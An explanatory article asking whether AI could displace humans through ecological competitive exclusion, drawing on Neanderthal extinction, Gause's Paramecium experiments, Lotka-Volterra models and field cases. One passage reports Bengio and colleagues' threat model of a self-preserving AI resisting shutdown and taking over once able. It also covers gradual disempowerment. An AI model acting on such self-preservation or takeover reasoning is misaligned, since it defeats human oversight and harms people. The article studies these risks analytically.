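# Could AI displace humans without conflict? Competitive exclusion and the Neanderthal comparison

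## What would it mean for AI to displace humans without conflict?

In ecology, competitive exclusion occurs when one population eliminates another by making better use of the resources both depend on. If two kinds of animal live on the same food in the same place, and one raises more young on it, the other can die out even if the two never fight. Some archaeologists think something like this happened to the Neanderthals after modern humans reached Europe, though there are several competing explanations. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether it could also happen to people. Machines that do human work better and more cheaply might leave humans with too little to live on, or merely with little say in how the world runs, without any machine attacking anyone.

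### Competition without attack

Ecologists distinguish two kinds of competition. In exploitation competition, a population harms its rival only by using up what the rival needs. In interference competition, it harms the rival directly, by fighting it, poisoning it or keeping it away from the resource. Holdridge, Cuellar‐Gempeler and terHorst (2016), in *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density*, note that exploitation depends on how much of the resource there is, whereas interference can occur even when the resource is plentiful. In their laboratory cultures of a single protozoan species, competition shifted from exploitation towards interference as crowding increased, so a contest that starts peacefully may not stay peaceful.

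Suppose two bakeries on one street sell the same bread to the same few hundred households. If one baker smashes the other's oven, that is interference. If one baker instead sells the same bread for less, customers switch until the other shop can no longer pay its rent. *Resource competition and technological diversity* applies the same pair of terms to firms, and links the form of competition to whether the resource can be divided. Rivals can share customers' spending, but they are more likely to clash directly over something indivisible, such as the only corner site.

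The biologist Garrett Hardin also reached for shopkeepers. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, cited the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who in 1883 considered two merchants with identical goods and observed that whichever of them cut the price alone would take all the trade. Hardin's ecological version has conditions. The two populations must not interbreed, and they must occupy the same niche in the same territory. If one then multiplies even slightly faster, it will in time replace the other completely, because a difference in growth rates compounds like a difference in interest rates. (Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka had derived the result mathematically by 1932.)

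The same conditions suggest how a weaker competitor can survive. The baker who charges more can switch to wedding cakes, much as a species might move to a different niche. Shopkeepers can also agree to fix prices or lobby for a protective law, and Hardin saw trade unions and minimum-wage laws similarly, as ways for workers to restrain competition before it runs its course. Unlike animals, people facing AI can use such measures, at least for as long as they control the law. Losing is also less severe for a bankrupt baker, who can find a different job, than for an excluded population, which has nowhere else to go.

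Much therefore depends on what counts as the same niche. A niche is the set of conditions and resources a population needs to persist, together with the population's effect on them. Hamilton (2025) recounts in *Scaling the human niche* that ecologists have argued over the word since Joseph Grinnell defined it in 1917. Eugene Odum described the habitat as an organism's address and the niche as its profession. G. Evelyn Hutchinson's definition is better suited to questions of exclusion because it covers all the conditions under which a population can grow and allows for competitors confining the population to part of that range. Humans fit this scheme badly because the ways they live vary so widely. Hamilton's examples run from a hunter-gatherer camp in central Africa to the International Space Station, and the range has been widening for hundreds of thousands of years. This variety should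 make humans hard to exclude entirely.

### Extinction, marginalisation and absorption

People who speak of AI "displacing" humanity may mean extinction, marginalisation or absorption, and evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another. In extinction, no members of the population remain. In marginalisation, the population survives with a much smaller share of numbers, resources or influence than before. In absorption, a distinct population interbreeds or merges with another, so it leaves descendants but no longer exists as a group.

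To attribute an extinction to competition, a researcher has to show that the population fell to zero and that a rival's use of shared resources caused the decline, rather than climate, disease or bad luck. In a surviving population, the warning sign would be deaths exceeding births because people could not get food, land or shelter.

People can be marginalised while their standard of living rises, because their share of the economy can shrink even as their total wealth grows. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) separates relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich in absolute terms but play a shrinking part in economic decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy. A falling share alone does not point towards extinction, because people in rich countries use far more than they need to survive.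 By Hamilton's figures, the average resident of the United States accounted for about 9,500 watts of energy use in 2014 and the average resident of South Sudan for about 200, while a human body at rest needs roughly 80. A modern food supply takes much more energy than the bodies it feeds, but energy use in rich countries could still fall a long way before it threatened survival.

Showing that one population absorbed another requires evidence about descent. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, published in November 2025, models one such case, in which small groups of modern humans repeatedly arrive, interbreed with the Neanderthals and dilute their genes until no separate population is left. This case falls outside Hardin's principle, which applies only to populations that do not interbreed. The nearest counterpart for AI is a merger of people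 with their machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described the inventor Ray Kurzweil's hope that humans would gain near immortality by becoming one with robotic technology. He also reported the computer designer Danny Hillis's reply that such changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Any dispute about whether such a merger had gone well would be over how much of each person remained, which a head count could not settle.

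### The Neanderthals as a comparison

Neanderthals were a kind of human that arose in Eurasia about 400,000 years ago and lived in Europe and western Asia. Modern humans from Africa had spread across Eurasia by about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared some 41,000 to 39,000 years ago, according to *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*. People compare this case with AI because a capable newcomer moved into the territory of a similar resident and the resident vanished, with no substantiated war between them. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* raises the possibility that the presence of modern humans alone kept Neanderthals out of the most suitable habitats. The cause remains unsettled. Researchers group the proposed explanations into demography, environment, competition and interbreeding, and several may be true together.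 Sahlins and Osborne (2026), in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties*, an excerpt from Peter Sahlins's book *Neanderthals Among Us*, describe how theories of the extinction tend to reflect the fears of the society that produces them, which is a reason to distrust the comparison's appeal. The two cases also differ because Neanderthals did not design, build and power their competitors.

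### From Butler's letter to the invasive species

The idea that people might be building their own replacements is old. Samuel Butler raised it on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, proposed that machines were evolving. Butler argued that machines were selected for their usefulness to humans, as animals are selected by nature, and that each generation of machines regulated itself a little better than the last. He expected machines to eventually rule the earth, and humans to live under them as horses and dogs live under humans, probably more comfortably than before.

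Butler expected this kindness because machines would depend on people. Machines could not eat people, and they needed people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them. Butler wavers on reproduction, first asserting that people will always make the new machines, then granting a few lines later that machines might eventually acquire reproductive organs, since it is in the human interest to supply them. The letter, which is partly a joke, ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler forecasts that people will be marginalised but comfortable, though by his reasoning the comfort lasts only while machines need people.

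The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1991), writing in *Artificial Life*, expected that need to end. They forecast that within fifty to a hundred years organisms designed by humans would reproduce and evolve. Their early and incomplete example was the computer virus, which copies itself and runs on its host's energy but changes mainly when a programmer rewrites it. They thought people would at first modify artificial organisms for commercial purposes, to the benefit of both. Later the organisms could revise their own designs and pass the improvements directly to their successors, as humans do through culture, and so change far faster than random mutation allows. Farmer and Belin thought economic and political pressure would push artificial life to human levels of complexity or beyond, and that this "may engender competition with humans". They did not see this prospect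 as simply bad. They thought humans might be the first species to create its own successor, and that it was shallow to shun artificial life without deeper thought.

Their discussion leaves open what the two sides would compete for. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested matter, energy and space, in a passage of the book *Robot* that Joy quoted. In a completely free market, he argued, robot industries would bid against one another for these resources and drive prices beyond human reach. People would die out as a side effect, because they could not afford necessities. Moravec's precedent was the northern mammals that crossed the Panama isthmus and, in his telling, eliminated almost all the marsupials of South America within a few thousand years. He thought governments could delay this outcome for humans, perhaps for a long while, by taxing robot industries and supporting people on the proceeds.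 His scenario is close to what ecologists mean by competitive exclusion.

The best-known recent version is in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues. They consider AI systems that would outdo humans and pursue goals on their own. They think an invasive species is a better model for the relationship than a predator, because a predator needs its prey and occupies a different niche. AI systems, they write, are "explicitly designed to occupy ours", since developers build them to do what people have traditionally done. When an invader has large structural advantages, the native species tends to end up in a diminished role, if it survives. They add that humans are now causing a mass extinction without intending to.

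Most of their argument, however, concerns conflict between an AI system bent on preserving itself and people who might switch it off. They think a bargain between the two would probably last only until the AI could take over, since deals tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. Butler had instead based the peace on the machines' need for people. The invasive species comparison fits the peaceful case less well than it seems to, because it conflates Odum's "profession" with the resources a population lives on. A program that does an accountant's job has taken over the accountant's profession but doesn't eat the accountant's food. Exclusion requires either that both depend on the same limited resource, perhaps land or energy, or that the accountant needs the lost wage to get food. Formal models have begun to include such links. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of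 Humans and AI* (2026), growth of the AI population can, under certain assumptions, drive the human population to zero.

### AI agents in late 2026

Bengio and colleagues define an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals, with varying degrees of autonomy. As of late 2026, AI agents can carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, especially in software development. They can also beat people at work that people enjoy. In the market experiment of *Creative destruction* (2026), games that AI produced without human help outperformed those of both amateur and professional designers, even when the researchers disclosed that no human was involved. The designers had expected to outsell the AI, and changed their minds only after seeing it at work. They had taken pride in their games, and national income statistics would not measure the loss of that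 satisfaction. The experiment covered one kind of digital product in one market, so it is weak evidence about nursing or plumbing. But it is evidence against the idea that buyers' preference for human work will reliably keep people employed.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system acts as the people it serves intend. Kulveit and colleagues use the word more broadly, for how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want. Their paper is about gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without a coordinated seizure of power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work. Alignment in the narrower sense does not protect against this loss of influence. For example, an agent that translates contracts exactly as a law firm asks is well aligned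 with the firm but still puts the firm's translator out of work.

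## How does competitive exclusion work, and when do competitors coexist?

### Gause's experiments with Paramecium

Volterra and Lotka had derived competitive exclusion mathematically. In the early 1930s, the Russian biologist Georgy Gause tried to observe it in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that lives in water and eats bacteria. In the wild, as Gause explained in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), a species that loses in one spot may win in another where conditions differ slightly, so both survive in the same area, whereas a test tube offers only one set of conditions.

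Gause put 20 individuals of *Paramecium aurelia* in some tubes, 20 of the larger *P. caudatum* in others, and 20 of each in a third group. Every tube held 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution and, as food, a measured dose of one kind of bacterium, which could not multiply there. He replaced the liquid and food every day for 25 days, and every other day he rinsed the animals to remove their waste. To count them, he stirred the tube, then removed and destroyed a tenth of its contents, so each count killed about a tenth of the animals.

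Grown alone, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each multiplied and then levelled off. Grown together, both increased for about eight days, until they were using all the food between them. Then *P. caudatum* dwindled while *P. aurelia* kept growing. Gause repeated the experiment with less food and better control of acidity. Grown separately, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. He compared volumes because *P. caudatum* is more than twice the size of *P. aurelia*. Doubling the food roughly doubled both figures, so food was limiting the populations.

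These numbers let Gause work out when the food ran short. The same ration supported 105 units of *P. aurelia* or 64 of *P. caudatum*, so a unit of *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food. On the fifth day the mixed tubes held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Together they needed as much food as 65 + (25 × 1.64), or 106, units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly what that species reached by itself. From then on, either species could grow only at the other's expense. Gause's daily sample removed a tenth of each species, which freed some food, and *P. aurelia* regained more than it had lost because it bred faster. Repeated daily, this eliminated *P. caudatum*.

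*P. aurelia*'s advantage over *P. caudatum* depended on the conditions of the experiment. The bacterium that Gause used as food gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. When he and two colleagues left that bacterium out, *P. caudatum* bred faster than *P. aurelia*, which still tolerated waste better. Which species had the advantage then depended on whether breeding speed or waste tolerance mattered more in the tube.

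In *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936), Gause described another pair, *P. aurelia* and *Paramecium bursaria*, that coexisted in tubes with a mixed diet of bacteria and yeast. Both species could live anywhere in the tube, but *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria floating in the upper layer, while *P. bursaria* made better use of the yeast that settled on the bottom. If Gause disturbed the balance between them, it usually returned. From some starting mixtures it never did, which he attributed to one species' sensitivity to waste products.

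### Hardin's four words

Gause credited Volterra and Lotka with the theory, and Hardin thought it odd that ecologists had named the principle after Gause. Hardin's own 1960 version was "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He admitted that all four words were ambiguous, and he chose them partly for that reason, so that nobody would mistake the wording for a finished theory. He added an "axiom of inequality" to the conditions described earlier (no interbreeding, the same niche, the same territory). It holds that no two real things or processes are ever exactly equal. Even a tiny difference in growth rates matters, because time magnifies it.

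Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary savings bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to what they hold. The confiscations correspond to Gause's daily sample. Eventually the depositor with the better rate has all the money. But if the two accounts start out equal, the poorer one takes about 140,000 years to shrink to a millionth of the richer, so an advantage that is decisive in theory can still act too slowly to matter over any period people plan for.

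The bank analogy is misleading because the bank pays the same two rates however much its depositors have, whereas a species' growth rate depends on how many of its own members and how many rivals share its resources. A species that declines while it is common may stop declining once it is rare, and so never disappear. The Lotka-Volterra equations allow for this.

### The competition equations

Picture an island that could feed 1,200 sheep if there were no goats, or 1,000 goats if there were no sheep. With 1 standing for sheep and 2 for goats, the equations are:

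dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of sheep and goats at time t, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are their rates of change. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ are what each animal adds to its population per year when the island is nearly empty. The carrying capacities K₁ and K₂ are 1,200 sheep and 1,000 goats. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is how many sheep's places one goat takes up, and α₂₁ is how many goats' places one sheep takes up. A coefficient of 0 means no competition, and a coefficient of 1 means that a rival does as much harm as another member of the same species.

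The fraction at the end of each line is the share of places still vacant for that species, sheep or goats. Each species increases while its fraction is positive and decreases while it is negative.

To find out which species survive, we can check whether a few goats could increase on an island full of sheep. N₁ is then K₁, or 1,200, and N₂ is close to zero, so the goats have K₂ − α₂₁K₁ vacant places. They increase if this number is above zero, which means that α₂₁ is smaller than K₂/K₁. By the same reasoning, a few sheep can increase on an island full of goats if α₁₂ is smaller than K₁/K₂. Each condition can hold or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

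| Can a few sheep increase among many goats? | Can a few goats increase among many sheep? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Sheep exclude goats |
| No | Yes | Goats exclude sheep |
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| No | No | One excludes the other, and the starting numbers decide which |

Where both persist, their numbers settle at the point where neither has vacant places left. Setting both brackets to zero and solving gives:

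N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁)

N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁)

If both coefficients are 0.9, a full stock of 1,200 sheep takes up 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080 goat places, more than the 1,000 that exist, so the goats die out. A full stock of goats takes up only 900 of the 1,200 sheep places, so a few sheep can still multiply among them. If both coefficients are 0.7, the sheep take up 840 goat places and leave 160 free. The goats then settle at (1,000 − 840)/(1 − 0.7²), or about 314, and the sheep at (1,200 − 700)/(1 − 0.7²), or about 980.

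With coefficients of 0.7, the goats survive, but at less than a third of the number the island would hold without sheep, and they make up about a quarter of the animals on it. The same equations that produce exclusion can also produce this marginalisation without extinction. As the coefficients rise, the goats decline gradually to extinction. At 0.8 they number about 111, and just above 0.83 they disappear.

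Marginalised goats can still die out later. If the coefficients stay at 0.7 but the sheep improve, perhaps through better digestion, the island could feed more of them. Once it could feed about 1,430 sheep instead of 1,200, the goats die out, even though neither the goats nor their overlap with the sheep has changed.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in either condition for survival, but they affect how long exclusion takes. With coefficients of 0.9, a small goat population among 1,200 sheep declines at 8 per cent of its maximum growth rate. Goats that could increase by 20 per cent a year on an empty island would therefore decline by 1.6 per cent a year, halving about every 43 years. A population with a maximum growth rate of 2 per cent a year would take more than 400 years to halve.

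Growth rates did matter in Gause's tubes. He used food consumption to estimate competition coefficients of 1.64 and 0.61, each of which is one species' carrying capacity divided by the other's. Those values put the two species exactly on the border between the model's possible outcomes, where, according to the equations alone, any mixture that used up the food would last indefinitely. But Gause also removed a tenth of each culture every day, which decided the outcome in favour of the faster breeder.

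### Who can live on the least?

Competition coefficients describe how much rivals harm each other, but not what they compete for. The American ecologist David Tilman started from the resource instead. His rule is that when several populations depend on one limiting resource, the one that can persist on the lowest level of it wins.

Every population has a level of the resource at which its births balance its deaths. Ecologists call this level R* ("R-star"). A population living alone brings the resource to its own R*, because it grows and depletes the resource when there is more than that, and shrinks and lets the resource recover when there is less. If an established population has an R* of 3 units and a newcomer has an R* of 2, the newcomer keeps growing until only 2 units remain. The established population then has more deaths than births and dies out. This is pure exploitation competition,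 because neither population has to interact directly with the other.

The competitor that grows fastest when food is plentiful does not always win. A common formula for growth per head is μR/(h + R) − m, where R is the amount of the resource, μ the maximum birth rate, h the amount of resource at which births run at half that maximum, and m the death rate. Setting growth to zero gives the resource level at which births balance deaths, R* = hm/(μ − m). Suppose a fast-breeding microbe has μ = 1.0 per day and h = 9, and a slow-breeding one has μ = 0.5 and h = 2. If a tenth of each population dies every day, R* is 1.0 for the fast breeder and 0.5 for the slow breeder, so the slow breeder wins even though its maximum birth rate is half as high. If the death rate rises to 0.4 per day, R* becomes 6 for the fast breeder and 8 for the slow breeder, and the fast breeder wins. Heavy losses favour fast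 breeders, and Gause imposed losses each time he took a sample.

Tilman's rule covers one limiting resource under steady conditions. With two limiting resources, two populations can coexist if each needs less of one resource than its competitor does, and each mainly uses up the resource that limits its own growth. This is roughly how *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* lived together on bacteria and yeast.

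### How different do competitors have to be?

The ecologist Peter Chesson gave a general condition that separates two things the competition coefficients mix together. One is niche overlap, written ρ, which runs from 0 when two populations share no needs to 1 when they affect each other exactly as they affect themselves. The other is the ratio of their competitive abilities, κ₁/κ₂, which shows how much better one of them copes with the conditions they share. They coexist if

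ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, ρ is the square root of α₁₂α₂₁, and κ₁/κ₂ is K₁/K₂ multiplied by the square root of α₂₁/α₁₂. When the two coefficients are equal, as on the island, the overlap ρ equals the coefficient, and the ratio of abilities κ₁/κ₂ is 1,200/1,000, or 1.2. The species can coexist only if this ratio is below 1/ρ. With an overlap of 0.7, that limit is about 1.43, so sheep and goats coexist. With an overlap of 0.9, it is about 1.11, so the goats die out. Both results match those worked out above.

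For two populations to coexist, each must limit its own growth more than it limits its rival's. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) uses the version of this condition in which each population must be able to grow from small numbers while the other is at its carrying capacity.

Under Chesson's condition, a weaker competitor can survive either by reducing its overlap with the stronger one or by catching up in competitive ability. At an overlap of 0.9, for example, the goats would survive if the island could feed more than 1,080 of them. A much stronger rival can exclude a population even when they overlap little. If the rival has ten times its ability, the population survives only if the overlap is below 0.1.

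Chance makes survival harder than these limits suggest. The equations treat births and deaths as a smooth flow, but a real population of 20 can disappear in one bad year. *Stochastic competitive exclusion leads to a cascade of species extinctions* (Capitán, Cuenda and Alonso, 2016) adds random births and deaths to a model in which equal competitors would otherwise coexist at any overlap below 1. In one case, where each species had a carrying capacity of only 25, coexistence was no longer likely once the overlap passed about 0.48. With a carrying capacity of 1,000 and the other settings unchanged, the paper's formula puts the limit at about 0.99. Chance therefore matters most to small populations, including those already reduced by competition.

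### What prevents or delays exclusion

Competitors overlap less when they use different resources. A refuge instead gives the weaker competitor a place where the stronger one cannot follow or does less well. If the island has cliffs that feed 100 goats and no sheep can climb them, about 100 goats survive whatever happens on the plain. Gause thought that such a patchwork explained why closely related species so often live near one another in nature. A refuge can support only a limited number of animals, so a population that depends on one may last indefinitely but remain marginal.

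A changing environment can prevent competitive exclusion. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many species of phytoplankton, the microscopic plant-like life of open water, can live together when the exclusion principle implies that only one should remain. Most of them need light, carbon dioxide and the same few minerals. The water has little structure to separate them, and in summer nutrients are so scarce that competition should be severe. Hutchinson's main explanation was that the plankton never reaches equilibrium, because conditions change before the leading species can eliminate the others.

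This explanation works only if the environment changes about as fast as exclusion happens, and if the changes sometimes favour the species that is losing. Lecture notes from Weber State University describe a laboratory experiment in which one species won at about 29 degrees and the other at about 32. A climate that fluctuated between those temperatures would keep switching the advantage between them.

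Stevenson applied the idea in a computer simulation of two populations foraging for the same food on a grid of 2,500 cells. They differed only in how readily they bred. In a constant summer, ten fast breeders invading a population of 100 slow breeders drove them extinct in every run, after 654 generations on average. An invader that bred somewhat more slowly took 1,223. When the simulation included summers and winters, the slow breeders carried food reserves into the cold season, while the fast breeders crashed and then recovered quickly from very small numbers. The two could then live together, in some runs for more than a million generations, but only within narrow ranges of season length and breeding rate. Outside those ranges, one of them still disappeared. Even within them, the two did not coexist in the strict sense, because fast breeders that started a winter in large numbers had eaten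 too much beforehand and starved.

A predator can also save the weaker competitor if it feeds mainly on the stronger one. If wolves on the island with coefficients of 0.9 take just enough sheep that the flock would level off at 1,100 instead of 1,200 without goats, about 53 goats survive alongside about 1,050 sheep. This small reduction in sheep is enough because the two species were already closely matched.

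Cheon and Ohta (2003), in *Suppression of Ecological Competition by Apex Predator*, studied a model in which competitors could also evolve to be more or less aggressive towards each other. Without a predator, both became more aggressive until one went extinct. When a predator hunted both, it harmed whichever competitor grew more aggressive more, so restraint became an advantage and both survived. This happened only if their combined aggression started below a threshold, and richer resources made coexistence less likely. Because the competitors in the model attack each other, the model is better evidence about interference than about exploitation.

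### Is the principle circular?

Ecologists can fit the competitive exclusion principle to either outcome when two similar species meet. If one dies out, they can call it exclusion, and if both survive, they can say the niches must have been different. Simha (2022) points out that anyone who accepts the principle has to find some ecological difference behind every case of coexistence. Any two species differ in something, so a difference can almost always be found, and saying that two species had the same niche comes to mean little more than that one of them died out.

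Hardin knew of this objection and granted most of it. He thought theory alone established the principle and facts could neither prove nor disprove it. He compared it to Newton's first law, by which a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Gravity acts on everything, so nobody has ever seen a body free of forces, and an observer could explain away any curved path with a force. Physicists keep the law because they test it as part of a larger system, and Hardin wanted ecologists to treat exclusion the same way.

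The comparison is only half convincing. Newton's system also includes laws that give the size of the forces, so it predicts how far a path will bend. Hardin's four words don't specify how much competitors must differ to coexist, and he conceded that ecologists did not yet know the larger system those words belonged to. A few months after his article, *Competitive Exclusion* (*Science*, 1960) found little justification for the principle as usually stated and warned that a "trite maxim" could lead researchers to neglect evidence. Hutchinson made better use of the principle's logic. Exclusion follows mathematically from a short list of assumptions, so a genuine counterexample shows that at least one of them is false in that case. For plankton, he suspected the assumption of equilibrium.

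Resource models provide the stronger reply because they let a researcher predict the winner in advance. The researcher grows each species alone and measures the level to which it reduces the resource before putting the two together. Because the prediction doesn't depend on the outcome, it can be wrong.

*Ingredients for protist coexistence* reports a test of this kind. *P. bursaria*, one of the pair that coexisted in Gause's tubes, carries green algae inside its body that supply it with sugars, and researchers can remove the algae without killing it. *P. bursaria* coexisted with competitors that ate the same bacteria when it had its algae, but one species excluded the other when the algae were removed. Both results matched predictions based on the R* of each species grown alone. However, food did not explain everything, because the numbers of one competitor varied in a way that suggested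 chemicals from *P. bursaria* were affecting it.

Gause had done something similar with two yeasts. Both produce alcohol as waste, and it stopped their growth before the sugar ran out, so he could estimate the competition coefficients from how much alcohol each made per unit of yeast volume. He then compared these estimates with coefficients fitted to the growth of mixed cultures. When the yeasts had some oxygen, the estimates were 1.25 and 0.80 and the fitted values were 1.25 and 0.85. With almost no oxygen, one estimate was still fairly close to the fitted value (0.46 and 0.44), but the other was 2.19 when the fitted value was 3.15. Gause suspected that other waste products were also affecting growth. The accuracy of such predictions depends on how well the researcher knows what limits growth.

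Even with that knowledge, an observer can sometimes be confident that one of two competing species will disappear but have no way of knowing which. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his colleagues kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. By Hardin's account, one species died out every time, but under some conditions the loser varied, even when they carefully controlled the setting. The competition equations produce this pattern when neither species can increase from small numbers and early accidents decide which gets ahead.

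## Does competition alone drive populations extinct in nature?

In nature, the losing species can often retreat, and predators, disease and people also affect the outcome. Clear examples of exclusion by competition alone are therefore scarce. One of the best comes from the citrus-growing areas of southern California.

### Wasps against scale insects

In the 1940s the wasp *Aphytis chrysomphali* occupied some 4,000 square miles of southern California, where its larvae ate the California red scale, an insect pest of citrus trees. In 1948 entomologists imported a related wasp, *A. lingnanensis*, from Asia to attack the same pest. *Competitive displacement between ecological homologues* (DeBach and Sundby, 1963) reports that within ten years *A. lingnanensis* had eliminated *A. chrysomphali* from nearly all of its range.

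Between 1957 and 1961, *A. melinus*, from India and Pakistan, in turn displaced *A. lingnanensis* almost completely from about 500 square miles of the interior. But in milder areas of San Diego County, *A. lingnanensis* prevented *A. melinus* from establishing itself, so the outcome depended on the climate.

Two other wasps, *Comperiella bifasciata* and *Prospaltella perniciosi*, attacked the same scale insect and coexisted with *Aphytis* throughout. DeBach and Sundby did not class them as "ecological homologues" of *Aphytis*, their term for species that fill the same niche. This fits the theory well, provided they did not base the classification on which species survived, the circularity Simha warned about.

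The food supply fits the theory less well. In some places one wasp displaced another while the scale insects they fed on were still abundant, and DeBach and Sundby concluded that displacement does not require scarce food. In *Competitive displacement* (1978), DeBach, Hendrickson and Rose made the same argument about the scale insects. The California red scale had eliminated the similar yellow scale from southern California without any apparent shortage or aggression, and the researchers thought the species that left more surviving offspring would displace the other.

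A difference in the number of offspring can explain why the losing population's share shrinks, but not why its numbers fall. For its numbers to fall, something must also hold down both populations, as the confiscations did in Hardin's imaginary bank. Natural enemies might do this, as might a shortage that a simple count of scale insects would miss, such as too few scales of the right size to feed a wasp's larvae. The *Aphytis* record is strong evidence that a similar rival can displace a population within a decade, but weaker evidence of how this happens.

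Some other displacements among insects and arachnids involve exploitation, and some involve interference. Many involve more than one kind of competition, and in many, factors besides competition also influenced the result.

### Grey squirrels and squirrelpox

According to the conservation charity Trees for Life, a pair of North American grey squirrels was released at Henbury Park in Cheshire in 1876, and more releases followed over the next fifty years. Greys have since replaced the native red squirrel across much of the United Kingdom. Both species live in woodland and eat tree seeds. Where greys are present, fewer young reds join the population, while the adult reds remain until they die. For decades this looked like a clear case of competitive exclusion.

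In the 1980s researchers identified a poxvirus in red squirrels. Grey squirrels carry it without becoming ill, but infected reds usually die within about two weeks. When two species share a disease or a predator and one suffers more, ecologists call this apparent competition, because the effect can look like a contest over resources.

Rushton, Lurz and colleagues (2005), in *Disease threats posed by alien species*, compared how fast red squirrels lost range with and without the virus. Where grey squirrels carried it, reds lost 76 square kilometres a year in Cumbria and 92 in Norfolk. In virus-free areas, they lost 4.4 a year in Scotland and 3.6 in Italy. The losses were 17 to 25 times faster with the virus. The comparison covers only four regions, which also differed in habitat, and square kilometres lost per year depend partly on how much range there was to lose.

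Rushton and colleagues also simulated the decline in Cumbria, where the number of two-kilometre squares with red squirrels fell from about 240 in 1997 to under 50 in 2002. Their model left out competition for food and still came close to the observed decline. But they had chosen the infection and contact rates that best fitted that decline, so the match shows that disease could have caused it but doesn't rule out a role for competition.

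The virus has a smaller role in models that include both causes. In *Immune interactions and heterogeneity in transmission drives the pathogen-mediated invasion* (2024), Howell, White and colleagues reran an earlier model in which greys replace reds in about 15 years through competition alone and in about 7 with squirrelpox. In their updated model, the virus also sped up replacement. They estimated that it spreads about four times as readily among reds as among greys. A few infected greys can therefore start an epidemic that spreads from red to red, and greys then move into woods where few reds are left.

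Field data from Merseyside help separate the effects of disease and competition. In *European red squirrel population dynamics driven by squirrelpox*, Chantrey, Dale and colleagues (2014) tracked a red squirrel population that fell by 87 per cent between autumn 2007 and March 2009, during an outbreak. They found little evidence that greys were harming the reds directly, but wardens had been culling greys there, so this was a poor test of competition. Howell and colleagues report that the reds later returned to their earlier density at two of the sites where greys were kept out. Disease caused the crash but didn't prevent recovery, though competition could have prevented it in a wood full of greys.

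Even in Italy, where grey squirrels displace reds without squirrelpox, competition is not the only factor. *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* notes that Italian greys pass a parasitic worm to reds, and that infected reds survive less well.

### The causes of recorded extinctions

The wasp and squirrel cases don't show how often competition drives a whole species extinct. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, reviewed theory and data and concluded that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, either worldwide or within most communities. Habitat loss and interactions between levels of the food chain, such as predation, mattered more.

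*Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?* (Gurevitch and Padilla, 2004) drew contentious statistics from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of threatened and extinct species. The list gave an introduced species as a cause of extinction for fewer than 2 per cent of the 762 species that had died out through human activity in the past few hundred years.

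Clavero and García-Berthou pointed out in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions* (2005) that the threat classification behind the figure covered only 39 of the 762 species and none of the 129 extinct birds, so most of the missing causes were blank entries in the database. They checked the 680 extinct animals individually and found causes for 170. Invasive species had contributed to 91 of those 170 extinctions and were the only cause cited for 34.

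In *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions*, Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019) repeated the exercise with the 2017 Red List. Introduced species were among the causes for 261 of 782 extinct animals and 39 of 153 extinct plants, and the sole cause for 126 of those 300. Almost half of the 935 extinctions had no cause listed. Introduced species were involved in 63 per cent of the rest.

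These totals combine competitors with predators and diseases. When researchers separate them, predators account for most of the vertebrate losses. In an analysis reported by The New York Times (2008), the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines blamed introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats for four-fifths of the vertebrate extinctions linked to invaders. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* also ranks predation as the main way invaders have caused bird extinctions. Blackburn and colleagues report that one species of predatory snail, which people spread across the South Pacific to control another snail, probably wiped out at least 134 snail species.

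Sax's explanation was, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor has the advantage only where conditions suit it better than its rival. A predator with other prey can also keep hunting a species down to the last few individuals, whereas competition among members of the same species eases as they become rare.

The evidence that predators cause extinctions also has weaknesses. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* (2025) questions whether foxes and cats caused the loss of Australia's native mammals. The most compelling evidence against them, according to the review, is that extinctions seem to cluster among mammals of the size they hunt. But the review argues that an influential meta-analysis, which found introduced predators more harmful than native ones, got this result because of four Australian studies of poison baiting that lacked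 data on the predators themselves.

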